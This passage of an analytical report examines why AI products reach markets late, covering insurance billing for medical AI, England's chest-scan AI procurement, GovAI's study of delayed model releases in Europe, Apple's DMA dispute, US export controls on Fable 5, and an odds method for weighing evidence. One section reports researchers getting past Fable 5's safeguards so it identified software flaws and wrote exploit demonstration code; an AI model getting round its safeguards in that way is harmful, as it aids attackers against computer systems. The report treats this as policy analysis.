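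The FDA has finished reviewing these products, so the approval date A in the launch formula has passed. If hospitals still don't use a device, it may have a capability limit that the review did not expose. Otherwise the cause is among the conditions behind the date C, such as payment, liability, procurement, staff, supply and demand. A firm and a regulator who argue only about each other's faults will miss all of these.

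### Authorised devices and actual use

American clinics bill insurers using standard CPT codes, created by the American Medical Association. Some codes cover only AI software, so insurance claims give a rough count of its use. *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI devices through U.S. insurance claims* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2024) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for 16 AI procedures. Only two uses had more than 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease. By then, the FDA had authorised over 500 AI devices, according to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology*.

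Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, looked for 11 kinds of AI software in the claims of about 16 million privately insured adults. Between 2018 and 2023, doctors used the software 14,133 times for 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900. Annual use rose from 335 to 6,939. One tool, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, accounted for 75% of all uses. Doctors used the other ten kinds a total of 3,558 times.

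Insurance claims miss a lot of medical AI. A hospital may subscribe to the software, or get it as part of a scanner or records system, and never bill an insurer separately for it. Epic's widely used sepsis model, for example, would not appear in these figures. Rare billing for AI therefore doesn't show that doctors seldom use it.

Other evidence also suggests that something besides the FDA limits use. Rural hospitals, hospitals without teaching affiliations and those in lower-income areas use AI devices less, according to *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*. FDA authorisation applies nationwide, so it can't explain that difference, but differences in money and staff could. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* points to payment, calling financing "the gatekeeper" of clinical adoption and counting only 16 billing codes for AI procedures.

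Doctors may also doubt that the devices help. An article by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A hospital that declines to buy a cleared device because of such doubts is not waiting for a regulator.

### The autonomous test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but regular screening largely prevents that blindness. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a general clinic do the screening. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor's involvement.

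The maker finished its main trial in 2017. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that, in about 900 patients, the system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 as the first AI in any medical specialty to make a diagnosis on its own. This was at most about 15 months after the trial ended, including the time the maker spent preparing its application.

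Other bodies then had to act. In 2020 the American Diabetes Association cited the evidence in its standards of care, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. The organisation that rates American health plans also changed its measures so that an AI eye exam counts towards a plan's score. Insurers began paying for each use of a few image-reading AI devices in late 2020, according to *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Parikh and Helmchen, 2022). The eye test got its own billing code, CPT 92229, in 2021, almost three years after the FDA's decision.

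For a clinic that would not buy the system without a billing code, the wait for payment was longer than the wait for the FDA. The FDA may still have caused part of the delay, because a faster review might have led to an earlier code.

If payment had been the only remaining obstacle, use should have risen sharply after 2021. Yet fewer than 5% of diabetic patients in a study covering 2019 to 2023 had an AI screening, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. That figure is lowered by the two years before the code existed, but the private-insurance claims also suggest very little use. The eye test can account for at most 3,558 uses in those data. Even if only one in twenty of the 16 million adults had diabetes, fewer than 0.5% of those 800,000 people would have had the test.

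Liability is an unlikely explanation, because the maker accepts it by contract. Poor performance is unlikely too. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned young people with diabetes to have the AI exam at their clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone offered the AI exam completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. Some of the researchers worked for the maker, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias.

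The remaining possible cause is the clinics, which have to buy a camera, train someone to use it and fit the exam into a visit. The insurer's fee may not cover the cost at a clinic with few diabetic patients. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The number of exams per clinic per month would be more useful, because a clinic that owns the camera and rarely uses it has a different problem from one that can't afford it.

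### AI for chest scans in English hospitals

In July 2023 the English health service gave 66 of its 124 acute hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks, £21 million to adopt AI for reading chest scans. The funding removed one common obstacle, and the programme removed another by requiring suppliers to show that they complied with medical-device and data-protection rules before they could bid.

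The programme still ran late. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, a study led from University College London, followed three networks closely:

| | Contract signed | Delay in signing | AI in clinical use | From contract to clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | | From December 2023 | 1 month |
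| First network | March 2024 | 4 months | September–December 2024 | 6–9 months |
| Second network | May 2024 | 6 months | July–December 2024 | 2–7 months |
| Third network | September 2024 | 10 months | January 2025 | 4 months |

By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts, or 65%, were using the tools. Signing contracts faster would not have been enough to meet the plan, because every network also took more than a month after signing to start using the software.

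Procurement was slow partly because losing bidders objected. Only two of the 16 suppliers that bid won contracts, and every network heard from rejected suppliers, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their trusts, so they had to appoint a lead trust or leave each trust to sign its own, which added several weeks.

After that, suppliers had to connect the software to each trust's radiology systems, which varied between trusts. A network that had already standardised its systems did this once. Another network replaced its systems during the programme, which delayed the AI but should make the next tool easier to install. Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection forms, and some committees met infrequently. One trust got its approval sooner by bringing its safety officer into a project meeting. Clinicians had to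 do all this alongside patient care during a busy winter. Trusts with a dedicated project manager moved faster.

The evidence comes from 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. It identifies the causes well but does not show how much of the delay each one caused. It may also make the rollout look smoother than it was, since one of the two networks that declined to take part was struggling badly with it. Even so, a supplier that blamed the medical-device regulator for its missing sales in 2024 would have been wrong.

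### What firms tick in surveys

Lobbyists often support a complaint about regulation with a survey of the obstacles to AI. The results depend heavily on which firms answer.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, surveys firms with at least ten employees. Spain's statistics office, INE, lists the survey items, which include whether a firm has ever considered using AI and, if it uses none, its reasons, such as cost. In 2025 about 20% of EU firms used AI, and another 11.1% had considered it but didn't use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), explains that the most quoted percentages refer only to that 11.1%.

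The US Census Bureau surveyed a different group, businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, and asked them why not. The survey ran from November 2025 to February 2026, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. About 56% of American businesses were in this group. The table gives North Carolina's answers, as reported by the Independent Tribune, because the state closely tracks the national average on AI use. It also includes results from a European Central Bank survey, described in *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026), and figures for medium-sized EU firms from *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

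| Reason | EU firms that considered AI but don't use it | All EU firms with 50–249 employees | Euro-area firms not using AI | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills | 70.3% | 10.5% | About 20% | 6% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 7.5% | – | – |
| Privacy or data protection | 52.7% | 8.0% | – | 22% |
| Cost | – | 5.7% | – | 7% |
| Not useful or not applicable | 17.8% | 2.1% | 30% | 63% |

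Eurostat's first column leaves out firms that never thought about AI, and many of those presumably have no use for it. The American figures include such firms, so lack of need is the most common reason given there. More than half of the firms in Eurostat's first column cite legal uncertainty, but only about 6% of all EU firms do, so a lobbyist and an opponent can each quote an accurate figure.

The American survey has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded, though that was still roughly 117,000 (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Small firms dominate the count, and the 18% of firms that used AI during the survey had 32% of the employees. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and after that it asked about use in any business function. Figures in a Federal Reserve (2026)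 note imply that just under 10% of firms used AI before the change, compared with about 18% at the end of 2025. Some of that increase must be due to the new question.

### Why a ticked box is weak evidence

Eurostat and the Census Bureau let firms tick several reasons for not using AI, but don't ask them to rank the reasons or to say whether they would use AI if an obstacle disappeared. In the Eurostat data, 70.3% of the firms that had considered AI ticked lack of expertise, so at most 29.7% can have ticked legal uncertainty without also ticking lack of expertise. That is about 3.3% of all EU firms in the survey. Firms that ticked both might not use AI even if the law were clear, because they would still lack people who know how to use it.

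Complaints about a lack of expertise can be more common where AI adoption is going well, because firms discover that they lack skills when they seriously consider a project. Denmark and Finland lead the EU in AI use, at 42% and 37.8% of firms, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Among medium-sized firms, 15.4% in Denmark and 14.0% in Finland cite a lack of expertise, compared with an EU average of 10.5%. In Bulgaria, where 8.6% of firms use AI, 3.6% of all firms cite a lack of expertise, half the EU figure for all firms.

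Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared these answers with actual use across 15 EU countries and 24 industries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms reported a mismatch, meaning missing data or expertise, incompatible systems or no use for AI. This link grew stronger over time, while the links with cost and with legal, ethical and privacy concerns grew weaker. This is evidence that legal uncertainty is not the main obstacle, though the mismatch category combines lack of skills with lack of need. They also warn that cause may run the other way, because wider use of AI can create a shortage of skills.

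Their study also found that rules affect adoption in ways firms would not report in a survey about AI. Adoption was lower in industries that rely on suppliers sheltered from competition, such as energy and telecommunications companies, and in high-turnover industries where dismissing staff is difficult. A manager may blame high costs without knowing that a regulation has raised the electricity bill. Surveys can therefore understate the effect of rules as well as exaggerate it.

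Some commentators overstate the role of causes other than regulation. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* argues that scarce capital and skills matter more than the AI Act. But its figures on capital cover venture investment in firms that develop AI, which is weak evidence about the firms that buy it.

### A test for each further cause

An investigator can test the other causes the same way they would test a rule, by looking for a place or period without the suspected obstacle.

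| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Use rises soon after insurers start paying, or is higher among patients whose insurers pay | Use stays flat after payment begins |
| Liability and insurance | Insurers refuse cover, or charge more than the product earns | Use stays low where the maker accepts liability |
| Procurement | Buyers that can skip a tender start much sooner | Buyers with signed contracts don't use the product |
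| Staff | Sites with spare or trained staff start sooner under the same contract | Well-staffed sites are just as slow |
| Parts or computing power | Firm orders are waiting on a supplier | Finished units or computing capacity stand idle |
| Demand | Customers who have the product rarely use it, or don't renew | Customers are on a waiting list at the current price |

Passing one of these tests does not show that the product is beneficial. Parikh and Helmchen warn that paying doctors for each use may lead them to use AI too much, so a jump in use after payment begins shows only that the lack of payment had been limiting use.

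When two obstacles both hold a technology back, removing either one alone may change nothing, so each can seem not to matter, as in the earlier launch-date example. It is therefore better to look for sites where only one obstacle remains. For the eye test, those would be clinics that already own the camera and whose patients' insurers pay for the exam. If these clinics still perform few exams, neither the camera's purchase price nor the lack of a billing code can be the reason.

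A shortage of computing power can delay an AI model just as a shortage of parts can delay a truck, though supply problems are easy to overlook in software. A firm can claim a shortage as easily as it can blame a regulator, so the best evidence is a dated order or a supplier's letter.

### When the government is also the payer

Some of these causes are partly the government's doing. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, decides which devices it will pay for. Courts and legislatures decide who pays for injuries, and public hospitals buy under procurement laws. If any of these holds a product back, a firm can fairly blame the government, but it may be wrong to blame the regulator that approves products.

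When an insurer refuses to pay for a product, patients and private hospitals can still buy it. Insurers usually want to know whether the benefit justifies the price, which the safety regulator may never have asked. Loosening the safety rule would not answer that question and could make it harder to answer. The trial behind the FDA's authorisation of the eye test also supplied the evidence that the American Diabetes Association cited in 2020. Even without the FDA's requirement, the maker might have needed a similar trial to persuade insurers.

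Liability rules can keep a product off the market by adding to its cost. Suppose a product injures someone once in every 100,000 uses and each injury costs the maker $1 million. Liability then costs an average of $10 per use, and a firm that earns $6 per use before that cost will stay out of the market. The firm could say that the law is keeping it out, but if its engineers halved the injury rate, liability would cost $5 per use and the firm could launch under the same law. As with an evidence requirement, the delay depends on both the rule and the limits of the technology, and a large enough change in either would end it. An investigator should therefore ask for the insurer's quote and the injury rate behind it.

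In the English programme, the trusts that demanded their own forms were public bodies applying safety and data-protection rules. A supplier could fairly have complained about repeating the same paperwork for each trust. The government could have dealt with this by making every trust accept a single form, without changing the medical-device regulator's requirements.

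## A case where rules were usually the cause: AI model releases in Europe

Payment, procurement and staffing explain much of the slow uptake of medical AI, but they explain less well why some AI models reached Europe late. An American developer that has released a model at home has finished building it and can sell it online without a hospital contract, so a long gap before the European launch needs another explanation. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published a study of these gaps and attributed most of them to regulation.

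### What the researchers counted

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all. They then used public sources to judge the primary cause of each delay, though a delay may have had other causes too.

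| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases that came late or never | About 26% | About 15% |

These add up to 68 cases. The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of them, or 82%. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready. The other three have no settled cause.

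Data-protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video met more barriers than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that they expect the Act could cause delays once officials begin enforcing it.

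In the percentages, a model that arrives a week late counts the same as one that never arrives, so the length of each gap matters too. GovAI checked how long Europeans waited for the best model of the day, as ranked by the research group Epoch AI. People in the UK never had to wait, while people in the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, to use Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app.

Software developers in the EU could build on Claude 3 Opus from the day of the American launch, so Anthropic was willing to supply the model to European businesses. But Anthropic's own consumer app, which had been open to American and British users since July 2023, was not available in the EU. A consumer app collects personal data directly from the public, so data-protection law is a plausible reason for the gap. Anthropic was also a young company and might have put off the work of serving customers in 27 countries.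 The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### How many decisions lie behind the 68 cases

Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 releases and 7% is about 26, for a total of 67, and rounding easily explains the difference from 68. A release that was late in both the EU and the UK therefore seems to count as two cases. If it counted only once, hardly any releases could have been late in both places, which is unlikely because their data-protection laws are so similar. The number of separate late releases is therefore probably well below 68, and could be as low as about 41.

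Double counting does not inflate the overall rate as long as the total is counted the same way. With 375 releases and two markets, there were 750 chances for a delay, and 68 delays is 9%. But the 68 delays are weaker evidence than 68 separate decisions would be. If Meta kept one model out of Europe because of one legal problem, that decision would appear as two regulatory cases.

One obstacle can also delay several releases in a row. While the Claude app was unavailable in the EU, every new model Anthropic added to it reached the EU late. Someone who lists each model separately will count several delays that had a single cause.

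### If some of the causes are wrong

Much of the public evidence about why a firm held back a product comes from the firm, either directly or through reporters. A company that withheld a model because it lacked computing power might cite the GDPR instead, just as drug companies left most of the FDA's objections out of their press releases.

It is easy to calculate how much error the main finding can absorb. If a fraction m of the 56 regulatory cases really had another cause, the regulatory share of all 68 cases is

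share = 56(1 − m) / 68.

| Regulatory cases that really had another cause | Regulatory cases left | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 82% |
| A quarter (14) | 42 | 62% |
| 39% (22) | 34 | 50% |
| Half (28) | 28 | 41% |

Regulation remains the main cause of most delays unless the researchers got at least 22 of the 56 wrong. That would be a lot of separate errors, but the cases come in groups, so one mistake about a firm's motives could change several at once. The researchers may also have undercounted regulatory delays, since a firm may describe a legal problem as "product readiness". If all three unsettled cases were regulatory, the share would rise to 87%.

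The strongest cases are those in which evidence of the intervention comes from the regulator rather than the firm. In June 2024, for example, the Irish data-protection authority asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta paused the training and said it would not launch its assistant in Europe for the time being, because without local data it could offer only a second-rate one.

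Yet in March 2025 Meta launched its assistant in Europe with a model that it had not trained on its European users' data. The first version there could only chat in text. The regulator's request had stopped the training on European data and so delayed the product Meta wanted to sell, but Meta could have launched a limited assistant without the training. The delay in launching any assistant was therefore partly Meta's choice. A researcher who has to name one primary cause would reasonably choose regulation, but that label would leave out Meta's part in the delay.

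### Similar laws, different delays

The EU and the UK had nearly the same data-protection rules, because Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. But about 15 more releases came late or never in the EU than in the UK, so the text of the law alone probably doesn't explain the difference. GovAI's explanation is that EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models.

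Language could also explain why a release reaches Britain before the EU. A developer that launches in English can serve Britain at once, but needs more languages for most of the EU. Ireland is a good test because it is an English-speaking country in the EU. Irish users waited for the Claude app with the rest of the EU while the British already had it, so a shortage of languages can't explain that delay. An investigator could repeat the check for the other releases.

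Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares what the British and EU regulators expect of AI developers, and finds that their guidance broadly agrees but differs on documentation and sensitive data. The British regulator published its expectations in October 2026, along with commitments it had obtained from the largest developers. It was therefore supervising developers, and it was still clarifying the rules after the period that GovAI studied, which makes it harder to attribute the lower British rate to early guidance.

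Comparing the firms supports a narrower complaint than the industry usually makes. All four developers faced the same European law, but Meta's rate of late and missing releases in the EU was more than double the 11% average, so the combined rate for the other three must be below that average. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, it would account for about 24 of the 41 EU cases, and only 6% of the other three firms' releases would have been late or missing.

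Meta owns social networks and wants to train on what people post there, so rules on personal data restrict it more than they restrict a firm without such posts. Meta has also campaigned publicly for looser European rules, and a model that Europeans can't have helps it make that case. Both explanations may be true. Either way, the other firms' records contradict the claim that European law makes it impractical to release advanced models, but not the claim that it makes it hard to release models trained on Europeans' social-media posts.

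Delays also became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. The researchers suggest that the firms had built up their legal departments and wanted more customers, or that regulators had made the rules clearer. On either explanation, data-protection law was no longer delaying these firms' public models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, is meant partly to make the data rules easier for AI developers. Loosening the rules may help firms train models in Europe, or bring features that a count of models leaves out. But since the public models of early 2026 were not delayed, looser rules would not have brought them to Europe any sooner.

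The AI Act had less time to delay releases. Its requirements for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so they covered the last ten months of the study, but officials could enforce them only from August 2026. The lack of delays in early 2026 is some evidence that developers could accept the requirements. Releases since August 2026 will be a better test, because firms may accept a rule more readily when they can't be fined for breaking it.

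### Apple's features and the Digital Markets Act

Technology companies most often blame European delays on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the AI Act and data-protection rules, according to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. The DMA requires the largest platforms, among other things, to let rivals' products work with their own. A count of language models from four developers is a poor test of complaints about the DMA, because many of those complaints concern phone and app features, and Apple, which has complained loudly, is not one of the four.

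In June 2024 Apple said it would not bring three features to the EU that year because of uncertainty about the DMA. They included Apple Intelligence, its AI tools for writing, summarising and editing pictures, and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their iPhone from a Mac. Apple said the DMA's duty to work with rivals' products could force it to compromise users' privacy and security.

Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones on 28 October 2024 and iPhones in the EU on 31 March 2025, five months later. The EU did not amend the DMA in those months, so the Act had not banned the product. It could still have delayed the release if Apple needed time to work out how to comply. The European Commission may have helped by spelling out some of Apple's duties to rivals earlier in March.

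A comparison between Apple's own products supports its claim. The Commission had applied the DMA to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's. Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024 if they set their computers to American English. In the EU, the feature came late only on the devices that the DMA covered.

But the update that brought Apple Intelligence to the EU's iPhones was also the first to support French, German, Italian and Spanish. Someone who uses an iPhone in German would have waited until 31 March even without the DMA, because the German version was not ready. For an English speaker in Dublin, the DMA may have caused the whole five-month delay. Apple's complaint was thus probably right for only a minority of its European customers.

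The DMA is a better explanation for the absence of iPhone Mirroring. Apple released the feature in the US in September 2024 and was still withholding it from the EU a year later, when it published a long complaint about the Act. The feature shows a phone's screen on a computer, so a lack of language support doesn't explain the delay. To judge whether the law or Apple's reading of it was responsible, an investigator would need to know whether Apple offered the Commission a compliant version and how the Commission replied.

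Lists of missing products go out of date quickly. In January 2025 a commentary in Fortune (2025) named OpenAI's video generator Sora, Meta's assistant and Apple's AI features among the launches that Europe's legal environment had hindered. All three had launched in the EU by the end of March, under the same laws. Anyone who quotes such a list should first check whether each product is still missing.

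### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Europeans lost access to a leading model because of a US government decision. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those working for Anthropic in the United States, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

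*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

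The order plainly took the models off the market, since customers were using them when it arrived. It is harder to say how far a safety problem justified the order. Anthropic tested several older and weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The government left the weaker models on sale. If Anthropic's findings are right, Fable 5's weakness added little to what attackers could already do.

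However, that is a firm defending its own product. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but a statement from CAISI would be better evidence. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models when he withdrew the controls. The word "now" is weak evidence that the new safeguards made a difference, but it doesn't show that the government would have kept the controls without them. Until someone shows that, the case belongs under both government action and safety, with the order as the immediate cause.

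The order also changed the product. Anthropic says the new classifier wrongly flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so Fable 5 customers in July got a slightly less useful model than the one on sale in early June. A count of the 19 days does not include this loss.

Anthropic could name the agency, the order and the date, which is more than most firms offer when they complain about a regulator, but it could not name the standard it had failed to meet. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The legal basis was doubtful too. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review calls this rule a strained fit for AI models, because the answers a model might later give do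 not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's own position is that potential access does not count as a release. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had withdrawn the rule that would have created a category for them.

Requiring evidence is reasonable only if the maker of a sound product can find out what to prove. Nobody had published such a requirement here. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and transparent procedures. It has proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much the method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's figures, Amazon's method would score very low on the first point. Anthropic has an interest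 in how such a scale works, but even a scale written by the industry would let outsiders check the next order against it.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time that the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department had done more tests and approved the wider release, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.

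The request can account for at most the 13 days between the two dates, unless OpenAI had planned to launch before 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives two reasons for the limited start. One is the government's request, though OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The other is safety, because GPT-5.6 was much more capable than its predecessor and tests can't capture every way people might use a model. OpenAI had therefore chosen stronger safeguards and a phased release, and it wanted to use the preview to learn whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work.

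The government's request delayed the public launch by 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June, and not at all if it would have spent two weeks on a preview anyway. OpenAI's earlier launches would help show which is more likely, since a firm that usually opens a new model to everyone on the first day probably changed its plan because of the request. It would also help to know what changed between the two versions. If OpenAI adjusted the safeguards during the preview, the delay served the company's stated purpose.

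Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI may be playing down the government's part in the delay because it will need the White House's goodwill for its next model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's framework for these reviews is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it, so outsiders can't look up what a developer must do or how long a review should take.

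The restrictions also divided the president's allies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the administration was departing from its own policy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks was arguing about whether the restrictions were wise, which has no bearing on whether GPT-5.6 was ready for the public in June.

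### Models that developers hold back themselves

Some models stay off the market without any government order. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos to the public because of the cybersecurity risks. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Anthropic instead shared the model with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and later the EU's cybersecurity agency. The model performed well, completing expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but Anthropic faced a capability limit because it had no way to let everyone use the model without also helping attackers.

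*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back.

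This is evidence of what employees believe, which is weaker than a test result. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, and developers send their summaries of the risks from such models only to officials in California. But the employees' account goes against their employers' commercial interest, and a release would probably make many of them richer. The same account would be less convincing from the companies themselves, because calling a model "too powerful to release" also advertises it.

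| Event | What the government did | What the safety problem was | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, June 2026 | Ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals | Researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards | Both, with the order as the immediate cause |
| GPT-5.6 limited to partners, June–July 2026 | Asked for a limited release, then approved a wider one | OpenAI was unsure how people might misuse the model | Both, in unknown proportions |
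| Claude Mythos kept from the public, before June 2026 | Nothing that forced the decision | The model could help attackers | Capability limit |
| Stronger internal models, November 2026 | No order reported | Employees doubt that the companies can control them | Capability limit, if the employees are right |

The last row could change, because the "requirements" in OpenAI's reply could be the company's own or a government's. If OpenAI set them, the cause of any delay will be that the model has not passed the company's own safety tests. If a government set them, they are an evidence requirement, and the delay will have two causes, as it did when Tesla had to prove its system safe to the Dutch regulator. Anyone who quotes the reply as proof that regulation is slowing AI should first ask OpenAI who set the requirements and whether it would release the model without them.

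## Weighing the checks together: delivery drones from 2013 to 2026

Checks on the same firm can support opposite conclusions. Its permit file may show an application waiting at the agency, while its crash reports show that its product isn't ready. An investigator then has to decide how much weight to give each finding, and odds are a convenient way to do that.

### The odds method

The method only works for a claim that is either true or false, such as "without this rule, the firm would have launched at least six months earlier". If the investigator gives the claim a probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4.

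For each finding, the investigator estimates how likely it would be if the rule were binding and how likely it would be if the rule were slack. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. The odds after all the findings are

final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

and the final probability is odds/(1 + odds). A ratio above 1 supports the firm, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means that the finding is useless however interesting it looks.

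The starting odds, or prior, should reflect how often similar complaints have proved right, but nobody has counted. GovAI's study of AI models counted late releases rather than complaints and covered only four developers.

A discussion paper from the London School of Economics can't supply the figure either, though it looks like a better source. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared patent applications before and after three sets of EU rules: the GDPR, the Green Deal on climate and the AI Act. Applications did not fall after any of them. After the GDPR, European applications for privacy technology grew by 23%, compared with 47% for American ones. Among patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which the researchers treat as higher quality, Europe was ahead by 71% to 44%. They also attributed only about 2% of the gap in research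 spending between the EU and the US to the strictness of market regulation.

These figures measure research, not product launches. A firm can patent an invention in the same year that a regulator blocks its sale. The test of the AI Act is especially weak, because its "after" period is 2021, when the Commission had only proposed the law. Another test of the GDPR compared the EU with a weighted average of other countries. Europe's share of privacy patents was 4.6 percentage points lower than expected, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

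The paper is still useful against the general argument that EU rules are stopping most new products, because such an effect would probably show up in patents and research budgets after several years. Citing "Europe's innovation crisis" therefore does little to support a firm's own complaint. An investigator with no better figure can start at even odds, then repeat the calculation with lower and higher starting odds.

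Suppose a drone firm says that the aviation authority is delaying its launch. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Finding | Chance of finding this if the rule is binding | Chance if the rule is slack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete application has been with the agency for eight months | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The firm already runs the same service under looser rules abroad | 50% | 10% | 5 |
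| Its test drones crashed twice in the past year | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

The ratios multiply to 7.5. Someone who started at even odds that the rule is binding would end at 88%. A sceptic who started at 20% would end at 65%, and someone who started at 80% would end at 97%. All three should now think the complaint more likely right than wrong, though the sceptic has good reason to look for more evidence.

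The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Press releases, trade-association figures and the articles that quote them often come from one source. If the investigator also found a newspaper article about the foreign service and multiplied the odds by 5 again, the 88% would become 97% without any new information. Other findings overlap only in part. A service in a second foreign country is a separate fact, but a drone that works in one country will probably work in the next, so the second launch might deserve a ratio of 1.2. The ratio for a new finding is how much more likely that finding would be under a binding rule than without one, given everything already counted.

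A rule and a capability limit can both be binding, so the probabilities that each is binding need not add up to 100%. The investigator should calculate each one separately. For example, two test crashes may halve the odds that the rule is binding and triple the odds that the capability limit is.

### 2013 to mid-2016: permission to test

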